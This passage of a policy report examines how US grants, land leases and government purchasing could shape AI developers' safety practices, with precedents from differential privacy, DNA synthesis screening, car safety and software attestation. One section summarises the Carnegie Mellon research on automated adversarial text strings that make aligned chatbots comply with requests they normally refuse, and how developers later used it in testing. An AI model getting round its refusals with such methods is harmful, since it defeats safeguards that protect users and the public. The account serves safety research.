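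|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | About $11 million in the first round | Research grants | No formal part |
| National AI Research Resource | Up to $35 million in total, over as long as five years, planned for its operations center | Computing, data, software and models | Donate some of the resources |
| AI Forge | $40 million named, period unstated | Up to $1.5 million for one year in the first round, plus computing | Helped choose the challenges; belong to the planned forum |
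| Alignment Project | More than £27 million in the first round | Usually £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing and advice | Give money |

### Methods that developers did adopt

Developers have adopted many methods that received public funding at some point, but cases in which that funding clearly changed a developer's safety practice are harder to find. The strength of the link varies, as three examples show.

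The best-documented adoption is of a method for making better images. NSF credits its machine-learning institute at the University of Texas at Austin with work on diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. It calls the work a key technology behind major Google products and mentions two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. NSF has an interest in presenting its grants favorably, and neither generator is Google's. Still, Stability AI did base its Stable Diffusion 3 on rectified flow, a training method that researchers at the same university published in 2022.

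A company adopted the method and said so. It is less clear that the grant was necessary, because researchers at Meta published a closely related method about a month after the Texas team. The company also had strong commercial reasons to adopt rectified flow. Developers have less incentive to adopt a safety method that makes their products slower or less capable.

Differential privacy did meet that resistance. It is a mathematical guarantee that the result of a computation reveals very little about any one person in the data. Formally, take two sets of data that differ only in one person's record. A method is differentially private, with a privacy parameter ε, if for every possible set of results

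P(result from the first set) ≤ e^ε × P(result from the second set).

Under differential privacy, if ε is 0.1, including your record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so an observer learns almost nothing about you from the result. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006. Google later used a version of it to collect statistics from its Chrome browser, Apple used one on iPhones, and the US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 census.

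Public funding was only partly responsible for differential privacy. Dwork and McSherry worked at Microsoft, and Nissim and Smith were at Israeli research institutions. NSF paid for much of the academic work that followed, including tools that made the method easier to use. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and elsewhere worked out how to train machine-learning models privately, and in 2016 a team at Google developed the version that became standard for deep learning. Academic and company researchers built on each other's work throughout, so nobody can assign a share of the outcome to a particular grant.

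Developers have been slow to train language models with differential privacy, mainly because it makes the models less useful. Private training limits how much each example can affect the model and adds random noise, which also makes the model learn less accurately. When Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained this way, in 2025, it estimated that private training produced models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Few companies would accept that loss unless a law or a customer required private training. More research could reduce the loss, and funding that research is probably how a public program could do the most to increase adoption.

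The case closest to frontier developers' own testing is about robustness. In July 2023, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University, including Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They showed that an automated search could find strings of text that made chatbots comply with requests they normally refused. Strings found with small open models also worked on some commercial ones, so the team could find the weakness without access to the companies' systems. They acknowledged support from DARPA, NSF and the Army's part of the MURI program.

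The team shared its findings with the companies before publishing. Blocking the particular strings was easy, but the search could find new ones. Developers' own researchers have since used the method, including in Anthropic's 2024 study of how long prompts can weaken a model's refusals.

The people involved probably had a larger effect than the paper. Kolter and Fredrikson helped found Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, and Anthropic has included Gray Swan's test results in the documents it publishes with new models. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee, which can delay a release. This route from grant to developer is unusually easy to trace, and it fits the evidence from other industries that companies gain more from trained people than from published ideas.

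Even in this case, the evidence that public funding changed developers' practice is limited. The team had several funders, including a nonprofit that provided computing, and developers had their own staff looking for ways around their models' refusals. Somebody else would probably have found a similar attack within a year or two. There is good evidence that public money helped produce the attack and fairly good evidence that developers used it in testing, but no evidence that this testing affected releases, such as a public record of a developer delaying a particular model because of the attack.

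### Why not leave it to the companies?

Companies can reasonably claim to do safety research better than publicly funded teams. They have the strongest models and can look inside them, and they can use their own teams' methods in the next model without a contract, a Pitch Day or a license. Google did the most to make privacy-preserving training practical for deep learning. Anthropic's safety computing for the first half of 2026 is roughly estimated at $350 million, almost nine times the cost of AI Forge.

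Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, said at the launch that companies have the computing and the large models, that universities do deep research and train the next generation, and that some research needs both. This is a good argument for joint projects, but it doesn't answer the objection by itself, because a company could hire the professors.

Publication is a better way to share safety findings than leaving disclosure to developers. A developer that finds a weakness in its own method can choose when to disclose it and how much to explain, and its rivals may keep using the same method in the meantime. AI Forge requires open licensing where possible, and its projects must qualify as fundamental research, a federal category for work whose results researchers normally publish and share.

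Companies also fund outside researchers directly. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines offered credits worth up to $50,000 for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests subjects such as measuring and forecasting risk but leaves the list open. The credits are for the company's own service, so they cost it less than their face value, and a researcher who depends on them might hesitate to publish something the company would dislike. Still, credits of this size are enough for many useful studies, and a company can award them faster than DARPA can award funding through a Pitch Day.

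Public programs also provide independence, but only in part. A university team can compare rival developers' models on equal terms, which no developer can do credibly. But AI Forge's challenges came partly from the companies, its teams may need the companies' models, and its main sponsor wants to buy AI systems and use them in war. Neither the seller nor the buyer would welcome a finding that a widely used military system fails under attack. The rule favoring publication would protect the team only if officials followed it under pressure, which no AI Forge project has yet tested.

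The two answers suggest dividing the work. Developers are better placed to build safety methods into their own products. Public money adds more where a company's own claims aren't enough, as in tests that compare rivals, shared benchmarks, and attempts to break a method that a developer relies on. The Carnegie Mellon attack was one such attempt, but developers were still free to decide how much to change in response. Public money can also support students who will take these skills into companies and government.

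## Conditions attached to grants, computing power and land

The grants that funded the Carnegie Mellon attack bound only the researchers who received them, but grant terms can affect others too, sometimes including the companies that sell to researchers. A government that gives a developer money, land or data could also ask for safety commitments in exchange.

### How a rule follows the money

The funding agency writes a term into the award, and the recipient certifies that it complies. A university that shares the grant with another institution has to apply the term to that institution too. Some terms limit which suppliers the researchers can buy from. If the recipient breaks a term, the agency can withhold payment, end the award or bar the recipient from new awards.

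A false certification can cost a grant recipient more than the grant. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim, and an employee who exposes the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

The Trump administration has used this mechanism heavily, though not for AI safety. In January 2025, the president told agencies to make grant recipients certify that they run no unlawful diversity programs, and to treat that certification as "material" to payment, which makes it easier to bring a case under the False Claims Act. Some newer certifications cover the whole institution, according to the law firm Hunton's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities* (2026). A grant to a physics laboratory can therefore affect hiring in the university's other departments.

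However, a company that takes no grant does not have to certify anything. A company eligible for a grant will weigh the money against the cost of meeting the condition, and few grants would cover the sales a developer loses by delaying a release. Officials have run into this limit before, in genetics and in research on people.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1976 NIH, the medical research agency, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. Many biologists feared that such work could create a dangerous microbe. The guidelines matched laboratory precautions to the risk of each experiment and prohibited a few experiments. NIH soon applied them to all recombinant DNA work at any institution it funded for such research, including work that someone else paid for.

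Companies did not have to follow the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research. Bills introduced in Congress in 1977 and 1978 would have covered them, but none became law. Most companies said they would follow the guidelines anyway, and in 1980 NIH set up a procedure for them to submit their plans for review voluntarily. Eli Lilly, for example, sought NIH's approval to grow insulin-producing bacteria in batches above the guidelines' ten-liter limit. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, whoever funded the work.

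The companies had reason to cooperate, since openly defying the rules might have revived the bills in Congress. Compliance also became easier because NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, as the feared accidents did not happen.

NIH could punish people who took its money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the approvals he needed, and he lost federal grant money for it. NIH couldn't punish companies in this way and didn't inspect them, so the evidence that they complied well voluntarily comes largely from their own reports.

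### Research on people

The Common Rule, which federal agencies adopted together in 1991, requires researchers to get informed consent and have a review board approve a study before it starts. It covers research that a participating agency conducts or pays for. The Food and Drug Administration applies similar rules to privately funded drug trials, which it can do because a company needs its approval to sell a new drug. Much other private research has no such rule.

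A Facebook experiment made this gap widely known. For one week in January 2012, in a study of 689,003 users, the company showed some people fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones, to see whether their own mood would change. People who saw fewer positive posts used only about 0.1% fewer positive words. Users had agreed to Facebook's data policy, but the company had not asked them about the experiment.

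When Facebook and two Cornell-affiliated researchers published the results in 2014, many readers objected. Cornell's review board had decided it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell professor saw only the results. The journal's editor published an expression of concern but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the Common Rule. Facebook changed its internal review later that year but faced no penalty under the rule.

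Maryland had closed this gap within the state in 2002 with a law that applies the federal rule to all research on people, whoever funds it. Two law professors argued that Facebook had broken that law, but the state brought no case. An AI developer that changed its chatbot's tone for a million users to see which version kept them talking longest would be in much the same position.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

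Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial providers, and a malicious customer could order part of a dangerous virus. The federal government first published guidance on screening orders in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's October 2023 order on AI made screening a condition of research funding, partly out of concern that AI could help people design biological weapons.

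The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) requires researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from companies that attest to screening orders. This gives providers a reason to screen even if they have never applied for a grant.

When grants require laboratories to buy DNA only from providers that screen orders, a provider's incentive to screen depends on how much it sells to those laboratories. Suppose a provider earns a 20% profit and sells them $4 million of DNA a year. It earns $800,000 from those sales, so it will pay $300,000 a year for a screening system to keep them, and it will probably screen its other orders too. A rival that sells them only $500,000 a year earns $100,000 from those sales and would do better to give them up, so a criminal with no grant could still order from it.

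The larger providers also had a screening program before the government required one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, an industry consortium already had a common protocol for checking both the sequence and the customer. The framework therefore adds mostly by covering providers outside the consortium and by setting stricter checks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists one set of screening rules for orders before October 13, 2026. After that date, the framework called for checking DNA fragments as short as 50 letters, down from 200, and for looking beyond a federal list of dangerous organisms.

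It isn't clear that anyone is enforcing those stricter rules. In May 2025, President Trump told agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with tougher penalties. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) still has a notice about this on its page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Agencies missed the August 2025 deadline and had still not produced a new version by July 2026, according to Legis1 (2026).

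Sources disagree on whether the old version still applies. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes Trump's order as canceling the funding requirement. The Wilson Center found in August 2026 that the framework still applied to federal life-sciences funding, but that no government-wide replacement with the planned enforcement had appeared. The condition probably survives on paper, but a researcher who ignored it would have a fair chance of facing no consequences.

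Even perfect enforcement would not cover buyers without federal money. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged the White House to work with Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded research and to write the funding condition into law so that a president couldn't drop it. In June 2026, researchers, technologists and former White House officials asked for mandatory screening in an open letter published in GEN, a biotechnology magazine.

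### What AI developers take from the government

Frontier developers and the companies that build for them do take things from the government, mostly in forms other than grants.

| What the government provides | Who receives it | Main published conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Land for data centers | Investors, energy companies and contractors, whose tenants could include AI developers | The companies pay; power costs must not fall on other customers |
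| Research partnerships, such as the Genesis Mission and AI Forge | Developers, universities and laboratories | Terms on the joint research, such as AI Forge's preference for open licenses |
| Loans and equity | Utilities and chip makers | Repayment, or shares for the government |
| Scientific data | Research partners | Protection of the government's data |

None of these arrangements is known to include a condition on how a developer tests or releases its own models. For example, the November 2025 order that launched the Genesis Mission told the Department of Energy to set strict security rules for outside partners who use its data and models. Those rules protect the government from careless partners but do not cover the partners' own products.

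Loans and equity have mostly gone to companies that supply power and chips, not to AI developers. In February 2026, the Department of Energy closed a $26.5 billion loan package for two utilities, Georgia Power and Alabama Power, according to its *Powering America's AI Future*. The government also agreed in 2025 to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel, without a seat on its board. Large companies do accept conditions when the sum is large enough. Chip makers that took federal grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, for example, agreed to limit their expansion in China for ten years.

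Officials came closest to setting a safety condition when they offered land. Days before leaving office, President Biden told the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to lease sites for frontier data centers. Under the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), leases were to require compliance with federal security standards for model weights. Owners and operators also had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, letting it evaluate any model that a company developed, ran or stored at the site.

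A developer could still have trained its riskiest model on private land. But the agreement would also have covered a model that a company only ran for customers on the site, which made the condition harder to avoid than one that applied only to training.

Trump revoked the order 190 days later, in the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order offers large data centers federal land, faster permits and possible loans, grants and tax incentives, but sets no conditions on AI safety. The Department of Energy asked for proposals at its Idaho site in September 2025, after the revocation, so apparently no company signed a lease with Biden's terms.

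The projects have grown since then. In Kentucky, the investment firm Brookfield and the power company NextEra plan a campus of more than $100 billion on the Department of Energy's Paducah site, with completion expected in 2031. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) links the campus to a White House pledge on electricity prices. In South Carolina, the department's nuclear security agency picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The Department of Energy's (2025) request for proposals at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, bans "entities of concern" and includes checks on foreign ties.

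These leaseholders aren't frontier developers, so a safety condition would have to pass from the leaseholder to the developer that rents the computers, much as a university passes grant terms to its partners. The condition would work only if developers wanted the site enough to accept it. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* compared 31 candidate sites and found that nearly all the federal ones would need major new construction to power a gigawatt data center. At that scale, energy costs about as much as the data center itself, so federal land alone saves a developer little. Faster approval may be worth a good deal, but federal and state rules on construction and power still apply, according to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026).

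Proposals for new conditions differ in what they would protect. RAND wants formal guidelines for these partnerships that would, among other things, assign responsibility for security, a matter that concerns the site more than the testing of models. The AI Now Institute, in *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, prefers to keep data centers off public land. Failing that, it wants Congress to attach enforceable conditions requiring them to be publicly owned and accountable to the public. Few private developers would accept public ownership, so these conditions might work more like a ban.

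A cheaper condition would be for tenants to pay rent in computing power. Applicants at the Idaho site could already discuss providing computing to the government, according to Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (2025). At Paducah, one-tenth of one percent of the planned 1.8 gigawatts would power about 900 AI chips, if each needs two kilowatts including cooling. That would be a large addition for academic safety researchers, who have few such chips, and a very small loss for the tenant.

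Officials could also copy the DNA framework and let grant-funded researchers use only models that CAISI has tested. If researchers spent 5% of the $4.2 billion federal AI research budget on commercial models, developers would share $210 million a year, less than 1% of what OpenAI alone spent in 2025. For that money a developer might well give CAISI early access to a model, but wouldn't delay a major release.

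In November 2026, SpaceX showed how a rich company can respond to conditions it dislikes. SpaceX, which like the frontier developer xAI is one of Elon Musk's businesses, was in line for about $738 million from BEAD, the $42.45 billion federal program for broadband in poorly served areas. It objected to states' financial reporting rules and penalties for default. *Fiber ISPs, Advocates Don't Like SpaceX's BEAD Deal* (Neenan, 2026) reports that a new model contract lets SpaceX take a grant of zero dollars and still promise service at the places it had won.

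If states sign, no federally funded competitor can take those places. SpaceX gave up the cash but kept a benefit it valued, and in return accepted a duty to serve customers. Officials who want a safety promise from a developer may therefore do better to offer something money can't easily buy, such as a fast permit or classified data, than a grant.

### Grants as pressure on state AI laws

The administration has used conditions on federal money to discourage state AI laws. In Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, the White House (2025) told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money not needed for building broadband networks. It also told every agency to consider whether it could make discretionary grants conditional on states not passing such laws, or agreeing not to enforce the ones they have.

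The order's stated reason is that AI services depend on fast networks, and that differing state rules threaten both. This link between AI laws and broadband funding is weak and may not hold up in court. The Supreme Court accepted in 1987 that Congress could withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, because Congress had stated the condition clearly and it served road safety. In 2012 the court rejected a threat to take away all of a state's Medicaid funding. An agency also can't freely add conditions that Congress didn't authorize. Congress never mentioned AI laws when it created BEAD, and the order relies on general provisions about approving plans and using funds, as Lawfare explains.

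Agencies have also missed deadlines under the order, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). By the end of September 2026, the Commerce Department still hadn't said how states could use the remaining BEAD money, about $21 billion, for purposes other than construction. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that New Hampshire alone had nearly $200 million waiting, more than ten times what it had received for building networks.

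Threats to grants put more pressure on a state than on a frontier developer, because a state can't raise $200 million from investors. Yet states kept passing AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Colorado is the most likely example of a state that gave way. In May 2026 its governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law that, according to the privacy group EPIC, removes many safety and testing requirements. But xAI and the Justice Department had also sued over the old law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), so the threat to grants was at most one cause.

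Another BEAD term stops states from enforcing certain laws on broadband prices and net neutrality against companies that take the money, in some cases even outside the areas the money serves. Consumer advocates urged California to refuse $1.42 billion in BEAD money unless the administration drops the term (Keith, 2026, *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*). An administration could attach a similar term to AI grants to shield developers from state safety rules.

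### The proposed rewrite of the grant rules

In May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies proposed rewriting the Uniform Guidance, the general rules for federal grants (Congressional Research Service, *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*, 2026). Two of the changes would affect every condition attached to a grant. OMB's guidance would become binding regulation, and agencies could end any discretionary grant "for convenience", without showing that the recipient did anything wrong.

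Binding rules could help safety. OMB could write a single clause on DNA screening or AI testing and apply it to grants across the government, whereas today each agency has to act separately. But the next administration could replace the clause, and OMB could just as easily use the same power to write the terms of Executive Order 14365 into grants.

If agencies could end grants even when recipients comply, written conditions would be weaker, because following them would give a university less protection against losing its money. Agencies would also have more leverage over existing grants, including those to states whose AI laws they dislike. Recipients with other sources of money would have more reason to rely on those sources instead, so the conditions would mainly bind recipients without alternatives.

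A federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the existing termination clause doesn't let agencies cancel awards because their priorities have changed, and the administration has asked for the ruling to be paused while it appeals (Lotshaw, 2026, *Feds Want Grant Ruling Foiling Priorities Stayed For Appeal*). Senate Democrats argued in July that OMB lacked the authority to rewrite the Uniform Guidance and that doing so would undercut Congress's control of spending (Greenberg Traurig, *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*).

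Congress then barred OMB from finalizing the rewrite, or one much like it, through December 11, 2026. The freeze is in the stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 2, which the Senate had passed 90 to 6, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). OMB has kept preparing, and Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026) reported that it consulted tribal governments in November before taking final action.

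## Government purchasing as a lever on safety

The freeze on the grant rewrite doesn't affect federal contracts, and frontier developers sell to the government even though they take few grants. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies in July 2025. A month later the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, added OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's products to its main catalog, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. An agency can refuse to buy a model until the developer explains its testing, which gives the government more direct influence over the company than a grant to a university does.

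### From a memo to a contract

Suppose a veterans' hospital wants an AI assistant to summarize patients' records for doctors. Federal rules pass through several officials before reaching the company that built the underlying model.

OMB instructs agencies because it can't instruct companies. Its main purchasing instructions are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which gave agencies 270 days to update their procedures. A companion memo on AI use adds precautions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. A hospital's AI assistant would probably count if doctors relied on it to choose treatments.

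Each agency then writes its own rule. OMB's newest requirement is that the government buy "unbiased" AI, and OMB told agencies to update their policies by March 11. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, issued a letter on the requirement in May.

A contracting officer then adds the rule to a contract, usually as a standard clause. GSA drafted one for AI in March 2026, revised it in June, and issued the final version on September 28, to take effect on October 19. It covers GSA contracts in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes into the model or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A contractor that uses a chatbot only for its own office work is exempt. GSA will add the clause to existing catalog contracts through mass modifications, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract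 Safeguards Take Effect*.

The company then has to supply evidence. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request four things for every language model: an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, guides for users, and a way to report bad answers. A model card usually describes how the developer trained the model, which risks it found, and how the model scored on tests. Large developers already publish most of this, so the minimum gives the hospital little information that wasn't already public.

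Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or the instructions that steer the model's answers. But the hospital may be buying from a reseller or a small software firm, and OMB acknowledges that what such a seller can provide depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) describes a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its model under a standard online agreement it can't negotiate. The March draft would have made that firm responsible for the developer's compliance. In the final clause, GSA asks it for "best efforts" in vetting its AI subcontractors.

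Acceptance is the agency's decision that the product is good enough. OMB tells agencies to test AI before they choose a supplier, where practicable. When agencies run independent tests, they must use their own data, which the vendor shouldn't be able to see. For example, a hospital buying an AI assistant to summarize medical records could run it on 500 old records that doctors had already summarized and count the dangerous omissions. A different official must also authorize the system before anyone uses it.

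The hospital needs a remedy if the assistant later fails. GSA reserves the right to suspend a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. The government can also end the contract for cause and charge the contractor for removing the system, up to 25% of the order. OMB wants agencies to label the unbiased-AI terms "material" to payment, so a false claim of compliance could lead to a False Claims Act case, as with grants.

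### Which terms concern safety

Federal buyers can now obtain some useful information about safety, but most of the rules concern accuracy, political neutrality, data ownership and price.

| Rule | Terms closest to safety | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memo on AI use, April 2025 | Human oversight and appeals for high-impact AI; agencies must stop uses that don't comply | Governs how agencies use AI, not how developers build it |
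| OMB purchasing memo, April 2025 | Tests before award; regular monitoring; access for independent evaluation | Exempts national security systems and intelligence agencies |
| OMB "unbiased AI" memo, December 2025 | Documents describing a model's known risks and the developer's precautions | Aims at truthfulness and neutrality; exempts national security systems; expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it |
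| GSA clause, October 2026 | Notice within seven days of weaker safeguards; government testing; human oversight; suspension | Covers only GSA contracts for language models |

None of these rules is known to require a developer to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, to protect the model's weights from theft, or to delay a release. They also do little to inform the public, since most of the evidence goes to the agency. One exception is the memo on AI use, which requires agencies to publish a yearly list of their AI uses and explain any waiver of the precautions for high-impact AI, according to National Law Review.

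The seven-day notice in the GSA clause comes closest to regulating a developer's own conduct. A contractor must tell the government about a change that materially weakens a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", increases its bias or makes it less truthful. If the developer serves agencies and the public with the same model, the notice will in practice cover changes that affect everyone who uses it. But GSA doesn't forbid such changes, and the notice may arrive after they are made. A contracting officer who learns that a model has become easier to manipulate into writing malicious code can suspend its use at the agency, while other customers keep using it.

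GSA can also run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. An agency with skilled testers could learn a lot from these tests. For models that work through intermediate steps, contractors must supply a summary of the steps the system recorded, but not an account of its internal reasoning. They must also disclose whether they modified the model to meet a foreign government's requirements. That might include changes made to satisfy a European safety law, although GSA attaches no penalty to them.

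The unbiased-AI requirement has drawn most of the debate. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. GSA's June draft turned this into detailed duties, including a ban on building partisan judgments into a model. The final clause requires "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the changes reflect how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement is (*'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

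Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that GSA can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that officials could interpret in very different ways. This matters for safety because an official could call a model's refusal to help with a dangerous request ideological, or call a model biased for declining to answer. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks officials could still try to coerce a vendor, though they have less room to do so than under the earlier drafts.

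Lawfare notes that the Food and Drug Administration is reportedly using a language model to help review plans for clinical trials. A model that invents a side effect during such a review is dangerous whatever its politics, so a requirement to admit uncertainty is also a safety measure, although it protects against errors more than against misuse or loss of control.

### When a rule for one buyer reaches everyone

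A safety term in a government contract can change the model that a developer's other customers use, but only under conditions that are hard to meet. The government has to buy enough for the developer to care, and the developer has to sell agencies the same product it sells to others. Officials need a way to check that the developer kept its promise, and the developer has to believe they will stop buying if it didn't.

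Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer earns $80 million a year in profit from government business, and agencies ask it for a safety change.

If the developer can add an extra check to a government-only version for $20 million a year, it will do so and keep $60 million, but nobody outside the government will benefit. If the change has to go into the shared model and costs $50 million, the developer still comes out $30 million ahead, and schools, banks and everyone else get the safer model. But if the change costs $500 million, perhaps by delaying a major release for months, complying would leave the developer $420 million worse off than losing the government's business, so it will give up that business.

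The developer will make the $50 million change for all its customers only if a separate $20 million version for the agencies wouldn't satisfy the contract. Officials who want the wider benefit therefore have to ask for something that is hard to confine to one customer. The developer can add a new filter to the agencies' copy alone, whereas a change in how it trains the model is likely to reach everyone, because training a second large model costs far more than changing the first.

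The threat is also weaker if the developer doubts it. If the developer sees only an even chance that agencies would leave, its expected loss from refusing is $40 million, so it would still make the $20 million change but refuse the $50 million one. Other customers can strengthen the incentive. If the developer is certain that agencies would leave, and hospitals and insurers would pay an extra $30 million a year for the safer model, it would accept a change costing up to $110 million.

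Federal contracts are small for the largest developers. The $200 million ceiling of one Pentagon agreement equals about 0.6% of what OpenAI spent in 2025, and the Pentagon is not obliged to spend that much. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also each offered agencies their products for $1 for a year, so losing an agency would have cost them almost no immediate revenue. The companies presumably cared more about later sales and about being known as a supplier the government trusts. This gives agencies more leverage than their spending alone would give them, but it is hard to say how much.

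OMB's rules on "lock-in" help make an agency's threat to leave a supplier believable, because they tell agencies to seek contracts that let them move their data and switch suppliers at low cost. Agencies can also turn down offers. GAO reported that the Army rejected proposals for AI targeting software for a new armored vehicle because of the price, around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year for the fleet. No comparable refusal over a model's safety is publicly known.

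### Cars, computers and software

The government has used its purchases to improve products before. The results fit the four conditions fairly well, although manufacturers also faced other pressure in each case.

In 1964, Congress told GSA to set safety standards for the passenger cars the government bought. The next year, GSA published 17 requirements for 1967 models, including padded dashboards, dual braking systems, and steering columns that give way in a crash instead of impaling the driver. The government bought tens of thousands of cars a year, less than 1% of the about nine million sold in the country in 1965.

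Even such a small buyer could matter, because a separate production line for so few cars would have made little sense and because an inspector could check each item. By the 1967 model year, American manufacturers had made dual brakes standard on their cars, and General Motors and Chrysler had put energy-absorbing steering columns in most of theirs.

Government purchasing probably doesn't deserve most of the credit for safer cars. Ralph Nader's attack on the car industry, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, came out in 1965, and Senate hearings embarrassed manufacturers. In September 1966 Congress gave the government power to set standards for every new car, and the first twenty or so took effect in 1968. Congress had told officials to base the first standards on existing ones, and GSA's standards for government cars were ready to use. The purchasing rule's clearest achievement may have been to give regulators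 a tested list to start from.

Computers are a clearer example of government purchasing influencing an industry. The Environmental Protection Agency launched its Energy Star label in 1992 for computers that dropped to 30 watts or less when idle. In April 1993, President Clinton ordered agencies, with exceptions, to buy computers that met the standard. The government was then the world's largest buyer of computer equipment. The change cost manufacturers little because they already had much of the technology from laptops, where saving power extends battery life. They also had no reason to make a less efficient model for other buyers. Within several years, most new personal computers and nearly all new monitors met the standard.

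Even so, the label was already attracting manufacturers before the order, so the order's separate effect is uncertain. Computers with a low-power mode also did not always save electricity. When researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later checked offices at night, they found only a minority of desktop computers using the mode, because people had switched it off or networks kept the machines from entering it. An AI developer could likewise supply a monitoring tool that its customers turn off because it slows their work.

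Software security is the precedent most similar to AI and the least encouraging. In 2020, hackers working for Russia hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a company whose network software many agencies used. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. President Biden responded with an executive order in 2021, and OMB told agencies in 2022 to use only software whose producers attested that they followed secure development practices. The government published the attestation form, which a company executive had to sign, in March 2024. Agencies were to collect it by June for critical software and by September for the rest.

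Most software companies sell agencies much the same product they sell to other customers, and the combined federal market is large, so two of the conditions held. The checking was weak because agencies received a signature and usually no test results. A company that couldn't attest to some of the practices could submit a plan to adopt them, and agencies could ask OMB for extensions, so the threat to stop buying was weak too. In January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement, calling the process unproven and burdensome, and let each agency decide whether to use the form.

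No public measurement shows whether attestation made software safer while it lasted, so OMB's description is hard to confirm or refute. A false promise to the government can still be expensive. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold agencies machines with weak software security and misrepresented that security. The Justice Department didn't need to show that any hacker had broken in. A developer that signed a false statement about its safety testing would run a similar risk if someone discovered it.

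AI safety does not yet have a purchasing specification as concrete as 30 watts or a dual brake line. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't exist because the systems vary so much. CAISI tests frontier models, but there is no public record of an agency using its results to decide what to buy.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

So far the buyer has been asking for more safety. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed a developer to accept less.

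Anthropic held one of the four $200 million agreements, and the military used its Claude models on classified networks. The company's limits ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", without any restrictions from Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27, 2026, to agree.

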